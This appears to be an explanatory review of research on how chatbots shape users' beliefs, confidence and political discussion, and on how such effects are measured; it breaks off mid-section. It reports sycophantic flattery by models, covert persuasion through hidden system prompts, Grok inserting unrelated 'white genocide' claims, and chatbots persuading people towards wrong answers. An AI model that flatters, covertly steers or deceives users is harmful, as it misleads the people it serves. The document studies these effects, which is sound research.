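# How conversational AI affects users' beliefs and the quality of discussion, and how these effects are measured

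## What counts as an effect on beliefs or on discussion?

A chatbot, also called conversational AI, is a program built on a large language model that answers a person in dialogue. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People use chatbots for help with work, lessons and personal advice, and sometimes ask them about politics. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,954 Americans from October 2025. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, compared with more than seven in ten from social media. Only a third of those chatbot users had been looking for political information; the others apparently came across it while using the chatbot for something else. The figures are more than a year old, and the share may well be higher now.

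Political scientists, psychologists and communication scholars who run experiments on conversations with AI use the word "effect" for several kinds of change. A conversation can change a person's opinion, or make her more certain of the opinion she already holds. It can also correct a mistaken fact, or change how she treats a neighbour who disagrees. A study that measures one of these changes is poor evidence about the others, so each needs its own name.

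### Why one chatbot gives many different answers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and its makers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) attribute chatbots' enthusiastic, overly agreeable manner in part to this later training.

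Makers also steer a chatbot with a system prompt, instructions that come before the user's first message and are usually hidden. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could steer what millions of users believe by changing a chatbot's instructions or training.

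A chatbot's instructions can greatly affect whether users reach the right answer. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind number triples such as 2-4-6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. One group used a default chatbot, meaning a chatbot as its maker ships it, with no added instruction to persuade, flatter or challenge, and 5.9% of them found the rule. Another group used the same model with an instruction to present random even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the participant had guessed, and 29.5% of them found it.

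Unlike a leaflet, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot's reply also depends on what the user has typed so far. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that assigns people to an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist soon steers the exchange towards courtesy, while a 22-year-old internet troll answers the opening line with an insult and the exchange escalates. Their conversations differ for reasons that probably also affect their political views. Researchers can fix the chatbot's prompt, training and settings, which Fresh and Shin call its policy, but they cannot fix the conversation or how users interpret it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that one user may hear the same answer as authoritative expertise and another as scripted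 corporate messaging.

### Seven outcomes

Wardle and colleagues note that most experiments on chatbot persuasion measure short-term attitude change, with one survey before the conversation and one after. Attitude change is only one of seven outcomes worth distinguishing, and a hypothetical user, Dana, can help illustrate the differences. Her town is debating whether to make its buses free. She believes that fares cover 60% of the bus company's costs, but the true figure is 20%. She spends an evening discussing the plan with a chatbot.

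| Outcome | How a researcher might measure it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Dana's support for free buses, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Accuracy | Her estimate of the share of costs that fares cover (truth: 20%) | 60% | 30% |
| Confidence | How sure she is that her estimate lies within five points of the truth | 50% | 95% |
| Attitude extremity | Distance of her support from the scale's midpoint, 50 | 10 | 30 |
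| Spread of opinion | Standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of support among Dana and her four neighbours, who all stand at 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Affective polarization | Her warmth towards her own party minus her warmth towards the other, each from 0 to 100 | 45 | 35 |
| Discussion quality | Share of her messages to her brother, who opposes the plan, that give a reason | 60% | 30% |

In a single evening, Dana's estimate has gone from 40 points off to 10 points off, but she is overconfident because she is almost certain of it. Her own view has become more extreme, while opinion on her street has converged. She feels warmer towards the other party but argues worse with her brother. A researcher would conclude that the chatbot polarizes people or that it does the reverse, depending on whether they measured only extremity or only warmth.

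Confidence and performance also diverge in real data. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with AI. Participants scored three points higher than a norm population but overestimated their scores by four points. The overestimate is the firmer finding, because a norm population is a weaker comparison than a group of similar people working without AI. In the number game, people with the default chatbot grew 5.4 points more confident on a 0–100 scale over three rounds, though hardly any of them found the rule.

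Confidence is worth measuring separately from position, even on matters of opinion. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker, Tormala and colleagues, 2014) defines attitude certainty as the sense that one's attitude is correct, and stresses that two people can hold equally extreme views with different certainty. In an experiment it describes, everyone argued against the same message and nobody was persuaded, but participants who believed they had resisted a strong message ended up more certain of their view than those who believed the message was weak. A survey that asked only about positions would have missed this difference, which matters because views held with certainty tend to last longer, resist later arguments and guide behaviour more. *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) reviews decades of attempts to merge certainty, extremity, importance and knowledge into fewer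 dimensions, and concludes that researchers should still treat them as distinct. Some chatbot studies measure certainty separately. In the work on gun control in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), participants stated their support and their certainty separately, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

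"Polarization" causes the most confusion. Bramson, Grim and colleagues, in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine phenomena that go by the name and suggest measures for each. The spread of opinion concerns policy views across a whole population, while affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Affective polarization can grow while policy views stay the same. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, in *Affect, Not Ideology*, argued for roughly this definition of polarization, based on the social distance between partisans. Researchers usually measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some studies measure only warmth towards the opposing party, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did with users of X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure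 to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Warmth also doesn't reliably indicate other political attitudes. In the experiments in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, talking with someone from the other party could raise warmth towards that party's voters, but it didn't change feelings about the party's politicians or attitudes to democratic accountability.

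Discussion quality is how well people exchange views, regardless of what they end up believing. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, look for reasoned engagement, willingness to compromise and the absence of uncivil or partisan attacks. They estimate that a counterargument with evidence, a respectful tone, openness to compromise and no party label draws a high-quality reply 47% of the time, compared with 24% for one with the opposite traits. Political attitudes did not change. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, similarly found that when an AI assistant suggested wording to one of two people in a political chat, the partner reported a better conversation but policy positions did not change. Argyle and colleagues relied on the partner's own report, while Heide-Jørgensen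 and colleagues scored the text of replies, so the two methods could disagree about the same exchange.

### Four routes to an effect

Researchers worry about four main ways chatbots could change any of these outcomes. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of merit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Misinformation is a concern when users believe a chatbot's false statements, though a chatbot can also correct users' false beliefs. Engagement covers how much and how often people use a product, as well as the design choices that increase use, which may favour keeping people talking over informing them.

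The routes overlap, and a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. In the number game, the confirming examples obeyed the true rule, but people went wrong because the examples also fitted their own narrower guess.

### How experiments isolate an effect

People who use chatbots differ from people who do not in age, schooling and much else, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of chatbots. Experimenters therefore assign treatments at random. With enough participants, the groups are similar on average in every trait, including those that nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from either the treatment or luck.

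Velez and colleagues divided 3,160 people in this way. One group had a single conversation on a set topic, universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. This is called overt persuasion. A second group spent eight weeks using a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view whenever a topic they raised gave it an opening, which is called stealth persuasion. The control group used an unmodified chatbot and, at the end, chatted with it about autumn. Comparing the overt group with the control group removes any effect of using a chatbot for eight weeks or answering the same survey twice.

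Random assignment balances the groups at the start of a study, but dropout can unbalance them. In Batista and Griffiths's study, 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. If the most confused people left, comparing those who remained is no longer fair. Even when nobody drops out, random assignment alone only lets researchers estimate the effect of being assigned to a chatbot (the intention-to-treat effect). Claims about a particular conversation need further assumptions.

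Many of these studies are preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many comparisons and publish only the one that worked. Researchers can still change their plans, but readers can compare the paper with the original plan. Batista and Griffiths, for example, had planned to exclude incomplete cases but recovered partial answers instead, and they disclosed the change.

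Chance always has some influence on the results, so researchers report a range with each estimate. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect of the overt conversation at 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.305 to 0.412. If researchers repeated such a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but this does not prove that there is none.

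The standard deviation (SD) is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average answer. Researchers divide an effect by the SD to compare results from different scales, and multiply by the SD to convert the effect back into points. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.36 SD is 0.36 × 25 = 9 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person then scores higher than about 64% of the control group. An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that one person in five moved by 45 and the rest didn't move at all.

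On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used, 0.36 SD equaled 0.49 points. When they recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The ballot figure sounds much larger than half a point on a scale, and it depends heavily on how many people were close to the line between yes and no. Studies also calculate SDs from different quantities. Batista and Griffiths's rise of 5.4 points equals 0.24 SD, but they divided by the SD of people's changes (22.7 points) rather than the SD of their answers, so the 0.24 is not directly comparable with the 0.36.

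### A dialogue and a feed

The natural comparison for chatbots is with ad-driven social platforms such as Facebook, X or TikTok, which earn money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. Users scroll through a feed of posts, mostly by other people, which a feed algorithm chooses and orders. Piccardi and colleagues describe a loop that many researchers suspect, in which users engage with posts that fit their politics, the algorithm responds by showing more of them, and the feed drifts further in that direction. Studies of whether this polarizes people have had mixed results.

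Batista and Griffiths emphasize that a chatbot generates its text on demand, whereas a feed selects from existing posts. A remark in a feed can also start an argument with strangers, while a conversation with a chatbot is normally private and involves no other person. Feeds show users political content they didn't ask for, whereas chatbot users generally pick the subject. Among the X users whom Piccardi and colleagues studied, 32% of the posts viewed concerned politics or social issues, but the researchers had screened out people whose feeds held very little of either. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

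Whether chatbots or social media feeds are better for public opinion depends partly on which outcome one considers. The claim that chatbots moderate opinion, for instance, concerns the extremity and spread of opinions, not their accuracy or the quality of discussion. The answer also depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time they now spend on a chatbot or a feed. An hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of angry posts, or it may replace reading a newspaper and talking with a neighbour.

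## How are changes in belief measured?

In the standard experiment, researchers survey people just before and just after a single conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that argued for a preset position. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Other participants only read a 200-word message from an AI model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

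Researchers who survey people before and after a chatbot conversation need a control group to attribute any change to the chatbot. Even without a conversation, answers vary between surveys, and people who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. The first survey mainly makes the estimate of the chatbot's effect more precise, because a person's earlier answer predicts much of their later one. Researchers also use it to determine which side the chatbot should argue against.

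Surveys before and after a conversation also don't show which part of it changed people's beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a platform that records people's beliefs repeatedly during a dialogue, so that researchers can see when those beliefs changed. But people who repeatedly rate their opinions may start to defend them, or work out sooner what the study is about.

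Studies can measure behaviour as well as attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. Researchers who want to know how AI affects behaviour therefore have to measure it directly.

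A study in which each participant has one conversation can show how that kind of conversation affects people who agree to have it, but not how often they would have one outside the study.

### What random assignment identifies

An estimand is the exact causal quantity a study sets out to estimate. Fresh and Shin argue that "the effect of a conversation" can refer to several estimands, and in July 2026 they proposed a notation to distinguish them.

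The researcher assigns each person to a condition, Z, such as "civil" or "uncivil" in a study of civility. The condition determines the chatbot's policy, π, which generates each chatbot message from the conversation so far. The chatbot opens with A0, the person replies with R1, the chatbot answers with A1, and so on. The whole sequence is the realized conversation, C = (A0, R1, A1, R2, ...). Afterwards, the researcher measures an outcome, such as trust in elections.

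| Object of study | Question | What the researcher would have to randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, Z | What does it do to people to be in the uncivil condition? | The condition |
| Policy, π | What happens if a company deploys one chatbot rather than another? | The chatbot's full set of rules, which must then stay the same throughout |
| Opening message, A0 | Does a rude first line matter? | The first line |
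| A later message, such as A4 | Would a rude reply at this point have changed the outcome, given everything said before? | That message, among people with the same conversation behind them |
| Realized conversation, C | What did this exchange do, compared with a different one? | The whole exchange, including the person's own half |
| A feature of C, such as incivility | What does incivility itself do? | Incivility alone, without changing length, emotion or anything else |

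An ordinary experiment randomizes only the condition or the policy. For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that incivility has no effect on trust in elections. Half the participants resemble the therapist who calmed the uncivil chatbot down, and they rate their trust in elections at 70 out of 100. The other half resemble the troll who traded insults with it, and they rate their trust at 40. Random assignment puts the same mix of people in both conditions, so both average 55, and the researcher correctly finds no effect.

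If the researcher compares calm and hostile conversations within the uncivil condition, hostility will appear to lower trust by 30 points, because the therapists had the calm conversations and the trolls had the hostile ones. Participants were randomly assigned to the uncivil chatbot, but their own characters shaped how the conversations went. Adjusting for age or party would help only if those traits accounted for whatever makes a person escalate.

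Researchers can estimate a message's effect at particular points in a conversation by randomizing which message is sent there. At a chosen turn, the software processes the conversation so far and picks the next message at random from a set of candidates. The meaning of a message still depends on what came before it. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that says it understands someone's concern about democratic institutions, which sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies. A stricter option is to limit both sides to a fixed menu of messages. The same conversations then recur often enough to compare, but they no longer closely resemble ordinary conversations.

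### From assignment to exposure

The effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect, is calculated from everyone assigned to a condition, whether or not they received the treatment. Nearly everyone receives the treatment in a nine-minute study, but many people may not in a study that lasts several weeks. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, universal basic income never came up for 40% of the people assigned to the stealth chatbot.

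The intention-to-treat effect averages over these people, so it understates what the argument did to those who met it. Suppose a chatbot moves 1,000 assigned people by an average of 1 point, but only 500 of them encountered its argument. If the other 500 did not move, the exposed half must account for all 1,000 points, or 2 points each. In general:

effect among those exposed = intention-to-treat effect ÷ rise in the exposure rate caused by assignment

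To estimate the effect of encountering an argument, researchers can divide the difference in average belief between the treated and control groups by the difference in how many people encountered it, measured as a share of each group. If nobody in the control group can encounter the argument, the divisor is the treated group's share. Otherwise, researchers subtract the control group's share, and the result applies to the people whose exposure depended on their assignment.

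Velez and colleagues found an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people whose chatbot argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD among people whose chatbot argued that side because of the assignment (Velez and colleagues report 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136). Dividing by the 60% of the stealth group for whom universal basic income came up at least once would be wrong, because a chatbot can mention a basic income without arguing for or against it, and an unmodified chatbot can also argue a side when a user asks about it.

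The division is valid only if assignment affects beliefs solely through exposure, a condition statisticians call the exclusion restriction. It would fail if, for example, a chatbot instructed to favour a basic income gave more pessimistic answers about jobs even when it never named the policy. The beliefs of users counted as unexposed would then shift too. If this slant alone shifted everyone's beliefs by 0.010 SD, the effect of exposure to the argument would be (0.034 − 0.010) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.05 SD. The division can also underestimate the effect if users sense a bias and begin to discount what the chatbot tells them.

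The assumption is harder to defend when the "exposure" is a quality of the conversation, such as empathy. Fresh and Shin point out that instructing a chatbot to be more empathetic may also make the conversation longer and more emotionally intense, and increase trust in the chatbot. Researchers therefore can't attribute the whole effect to empathy.

The formula also requires monotonicity, which means that assignment never pushes anyone's exposure in the opposite direction to the one intended. A hostile chatbot may well violate this condition, because some people respond to hostility by being extra warm. For example, among 100 people, the uncivil condition might make 50 conversations hostile that would otherwise have been civil, and 20 civil that would otherwise have been hostile. If hostility lowers trust by 4 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the first group loses 200 points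 in total and the second gains 200. The researcher would then estimate an effect of zero, even though hostility lowers trust in both groups.

### Separating stance from strength

Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if the survey answers don't show what changed in people's beliefs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the side people take from how strongly they take it. In the experiment, 304 people in the US rated 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree). They rated each one again after reading a short AI reply. The replies varied in detail and in tone, which was hedged, neutral or emphatic.

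Wu and colleagues derived two measures from the slider. A belief switch means that the person crossed the midpoint. A belief shift is the distance she moved towards the AI's side, and it is negative if she moved away:

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here, *a* is +1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who goes from 60 to 90 after a supportive reply has shifted by 30 points without switching sides, while someone who goes from 55 to 45 after a critical reply has switched sides but shifted by only 10 points.

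In 21% of trials, people switched to the AI's side. In another 38%, they moved towards its position without changing sides, which a yes-or-no question would have recorded as no change. Detailed replies increased both the rate of switching and the average shift towards the AI's position. Neutral and emphatic replies both moved people further than hedged ones (15.6 and 13.2 points on average, against 10.6), but only neutral replies produced detectably more switches than hedged ones. Counting only switches would therefore have missed the effect of an emphatic tone.

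The slider measures certainty only for factual claims, where a rating of 90 is a probability and so expresses both a stance and a degree of certainty. For an opinion, it shows only how much a person agrees, so "strength" is closer to attitude extremity than to certainty, which would need its own question. Wu and colleagues also barred participants from choosing exactly 50, so an undecided person who moved from 49 to 51 counted as having switched.

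The experiment showed participants one prewritten AI reply per claim rather than a real dialogue, and it had no control condition in which people rated a claim twice without seeing a reply. Its comparison between tones is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how much beliefs moved overall. Participants also misread which side the AI had taken in almost 10% of trials, which complicates any measure of movement "towards the AI". They moved away from the AI's actual position in 19% of trials, but away from the position they thought it had taken in only 12%.

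### Studies that last for days or weeks

Longer studies can show whether effects build up, fade or depend on familiarity with the chatbot, but what they can measure depends on which groups they compare. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another drew on a survey users had filled in beforehand, and a third had no personal information. Users of the personalized versions came to differ in how they sought advice and shared information. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can isolate the effect of personalization but not the effect of using a chatbot for five days.

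In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their conviction mostly stayed close to its starting level, while the opinion change they reported varied more. People who trusted AI more reported more change.

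The claim in the title is stronger than this design can support. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so any drop during that conversation went unrecorded. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants also differed in their trust in AI before the study began, so something else about the people who trusted AI more could explain why they reported more change. Still, the gap between the two ratings suggests that asking people whether a chatbot changed their mind is a poor substitute for asking what they think before and after.

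A field experiment adds a randomized control group, which Carrillo and colleagues lacked, and lets people use the chatbot for their own purposes. The main example is the stealth study, whose seven weekly surveys gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear sign of growth over time. So far, there is little evidence that repeated use gradually shifts opinions, but neither study tested weekly, openly persuasive conversations against a control group.

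### Threats to validity

Participants may guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. After the overt conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, people were much more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn, by 1.55 SD. In the stealth group the difference was only 0.13 SD, although everyone had learned from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. Some people in the overt group may have raised their ratings to be helpful, and others may have held more firmly to their original views. Randomization does not remove this problem, since only the treated group knows which answer the chatbot was promoting. Researchers can reduce it by placing the key question among unrelated ones, as the weekly surveys did with other policy questions, or by recording an action that takes some effort, such as signing a petition.

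Participants who are paid may give a chatbot more attention than they otherwise would. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, so most of the average conversation was voluntary, but they had already set aside the time for a survey.

Participants also drop out. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four conversations, and those who found arguing with a chatbot tedious or upsetting were probably less likely to finish. In the eight-week experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and the researchers detected no difference between groups in who responded, so dropout is unlikely to have biased the comparison between them. The participants may still not be typical of voters, since only 4,423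 people enrolled after emails went to 4.97 million registered voters.

Most studies last measure beliefs minutes after the conversation ends. Before the main part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.168 SD at first, and about 60% of that effect (0.101 SD) remained three weeks later. They did not measure how much of the effect of their overt conversation about basic income lasted, because they dropped a survey planned for four weeks later after seeing how small the stealth effect was.

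### Chat logs

Researchers can use logs of real conversations to see what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots reply, without a survey that might alert users to being studied. To count conversations about the 2026 midterm elections on their platform, Velez and colleagues searched users' messages for election terms and the names of candidates. They counted a common surname only if the same message also contained an office or an election term. They found 1,501 such conversations among 202,521, or 0.7%. The count depends on the word list, so it would miss a question about rents that later sways someone's vote.

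Conversation logs do not record what users believed before or after a conversation. Researchers could link the logs to surveys, but users who had different conversations may already have differed from each other, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the conversations. For instance, people who receive flattering answers may be the ones who seek them.

Researchers can learn something about how instructions affect a chatbot by replaying logged conversations. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot real opening messages from users, along with hidden instructions to argue for or against basic income, and counted how often it raised the subject. It did so in 30% of conversations when told to argue for basic income and in 23% when told to argue against it. The gap was larger in live use. A replay can show how a new instruction changes the chatbot's next message, but the user's later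 messages in the log still respond to what the chatbot originally said.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also have a language model play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. They give the model a persona (say, a 45-year-old nurse who mildly supports a policy), show it an argument, and have it generate the persona's new opinion. They can run thousands of these exchanges, including ones that would be unethical with real people.

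*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can simulate how individual people's beliefs change. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on three topics before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then each simulated every participant, using the same comments and that person's demographics, personality scores and starting opinion.

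Five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction, but they could still be wrong about individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. GPT-5 Mini's average was the closest, off by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. The models generally gave too many neutral answers. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating. Stronger models have come out since, but in this test the newer and more capable models did not always do better.

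When the models had to infer the starting opinions from the personas, none of the six reproduced people's initial or final opinions. This is a serious problem for long simulations, in which each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call the likely result "simulation drift". Their participants read comments and did not talk with a chatbot, so the test did not directly measure how well models simulate dialogue, where the model would also have to write the user's half of the conversation.

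Better simulations may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* replaces the plain persona with a statistical model that tracks the simulated person's beliefs from message to message. Its simulated users scored 81 for human-likeness, against 64 for ordinary simulated users and 80 for a human reference. But researchers can only establish that a simulator behaves like people by comparing it with people, so they would still need to run at least part of the human experiment for a new chatbot or an untested topic.

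## How far can a chatbot told to persuade move opinions?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, one conversation with a chatbot told to argue for one side of an issue moved people an average of 9.4 points towards that side on a 100-point scale. The effect was measured immediately after the conversation, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the chatbot's position at the start, the average effect was 15.2 points.

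### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The researchers found that larger models are more persuasive, but only modestly. If persuasiveness rose steeply with size, the companies and governments with the most computing power would gain a growing advantage. A model with ten times the computing power behind its initial training moved people about 1.6 points further. Two versions of GPT-4o of apparently equal size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, known as post-training. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

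The researchers then tried post-training models to be more persuasive. Having a model imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment made no detectable difference. They got better results with a second model, called a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group without much computing power could build a strong persuader. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

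How persuasive the chatbots were also depended on their instructions. The researchers randomly gave chatbots one of eight prompts, including a basic one with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement (points) | Movement without the change |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
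| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues (Llama models) | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) | 7.3 |

In relative terms, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, prompt, post-training and personalization would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

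### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Preferences between well-known candidates should be harder to shift than views on policy questions, which are often unfamiliar and may be loosely held. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the conversations changed candidate preferences in all three countries. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads. Nature Asia, the publisher's regional news site, points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The effects therefore didn't depend on hiding the attempt to persuade, but the voters had also agreed to listen to the chatbots.

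The comparison with ads was indirect because the figures for ads came from earlier experiments with other people in other settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared ads and chatbots directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to an unrelated video, a real campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or a chatbot. The campaign-style video raised the share who supported cheaper in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, the federal minimum wage, the video failed to display, so Chen and colleagues adjusted a result from an earlier study. They estimated the ad's effect at 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots' at 13.6. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, whereas the UK experiments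 reported points on a 100-point scale.

The median chatbot conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. It took much more attention than a one-minute video. A campaign can show an ad to people who have no interest in politics, but few people outside a paid study debate policy with a chatbot.

All four companies' models carried out the persuasion task in every conversation, and the differences between them were smaller than the effect of talking to any of them rather than to none. Claude Sonnet 4 moved opinions most on both issues, by 22.4 percentage points on immigration and 15.9 on the minimum wage. Grok 4 came last on immigration, at 18.8, but GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Grok on the minimum wage. Across this experiment and another in November 2025 with newer models, Chen and colleagues rank Claude models as the most persuasive and Grok as the least. These rankings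 may not last, because a change in post-training altered GPT-4o's persuasiveness by about as much as the gap between first and last place on immigration, though this was measured on a different scale.

### Chatbots against skilled persuaders

Early comparisons with human persuaders gave mixed results. Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, with wide variation between studies. Many of the humans in such comparisons had little reason to try hard. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, offered the best human persuaders a £10 bonus. Americans took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to an answer. A random draw decided whether the partner should push the right or wrong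 answer to each question. Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than human partners did, whichever answer it pushed, so they scored higher with Claude than with a human when the partner was truthful and lower when the partner was deceptive. Quiz takers could win prizes for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist bad advice.

But the human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online participants. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for the strongest human persuaders they could find. Their four experiments had a total of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and 56 debaters, including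 four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The top performers in the trained and selected groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Movement they caused (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
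| Tournament winners | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other figures pool three experiments. The coaching tool let 43 returning debaters practise against the chatbot, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. Even the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the chatbots.

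The contest suited the chatbots in some ways. It took place entirely in writing, between strangers, whereas canvassers normally work face to face. Nobody could paste in text, so the debaters had to type out arguments they had prepared. These experiments can't rule out that a friend, a doctor or a skilled speaker in a room would do better.

### Why chatbots persuade

The best-supported explanation is that chatbots supply a lot of relevant information very quickly. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some chatbots to replies of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. These chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

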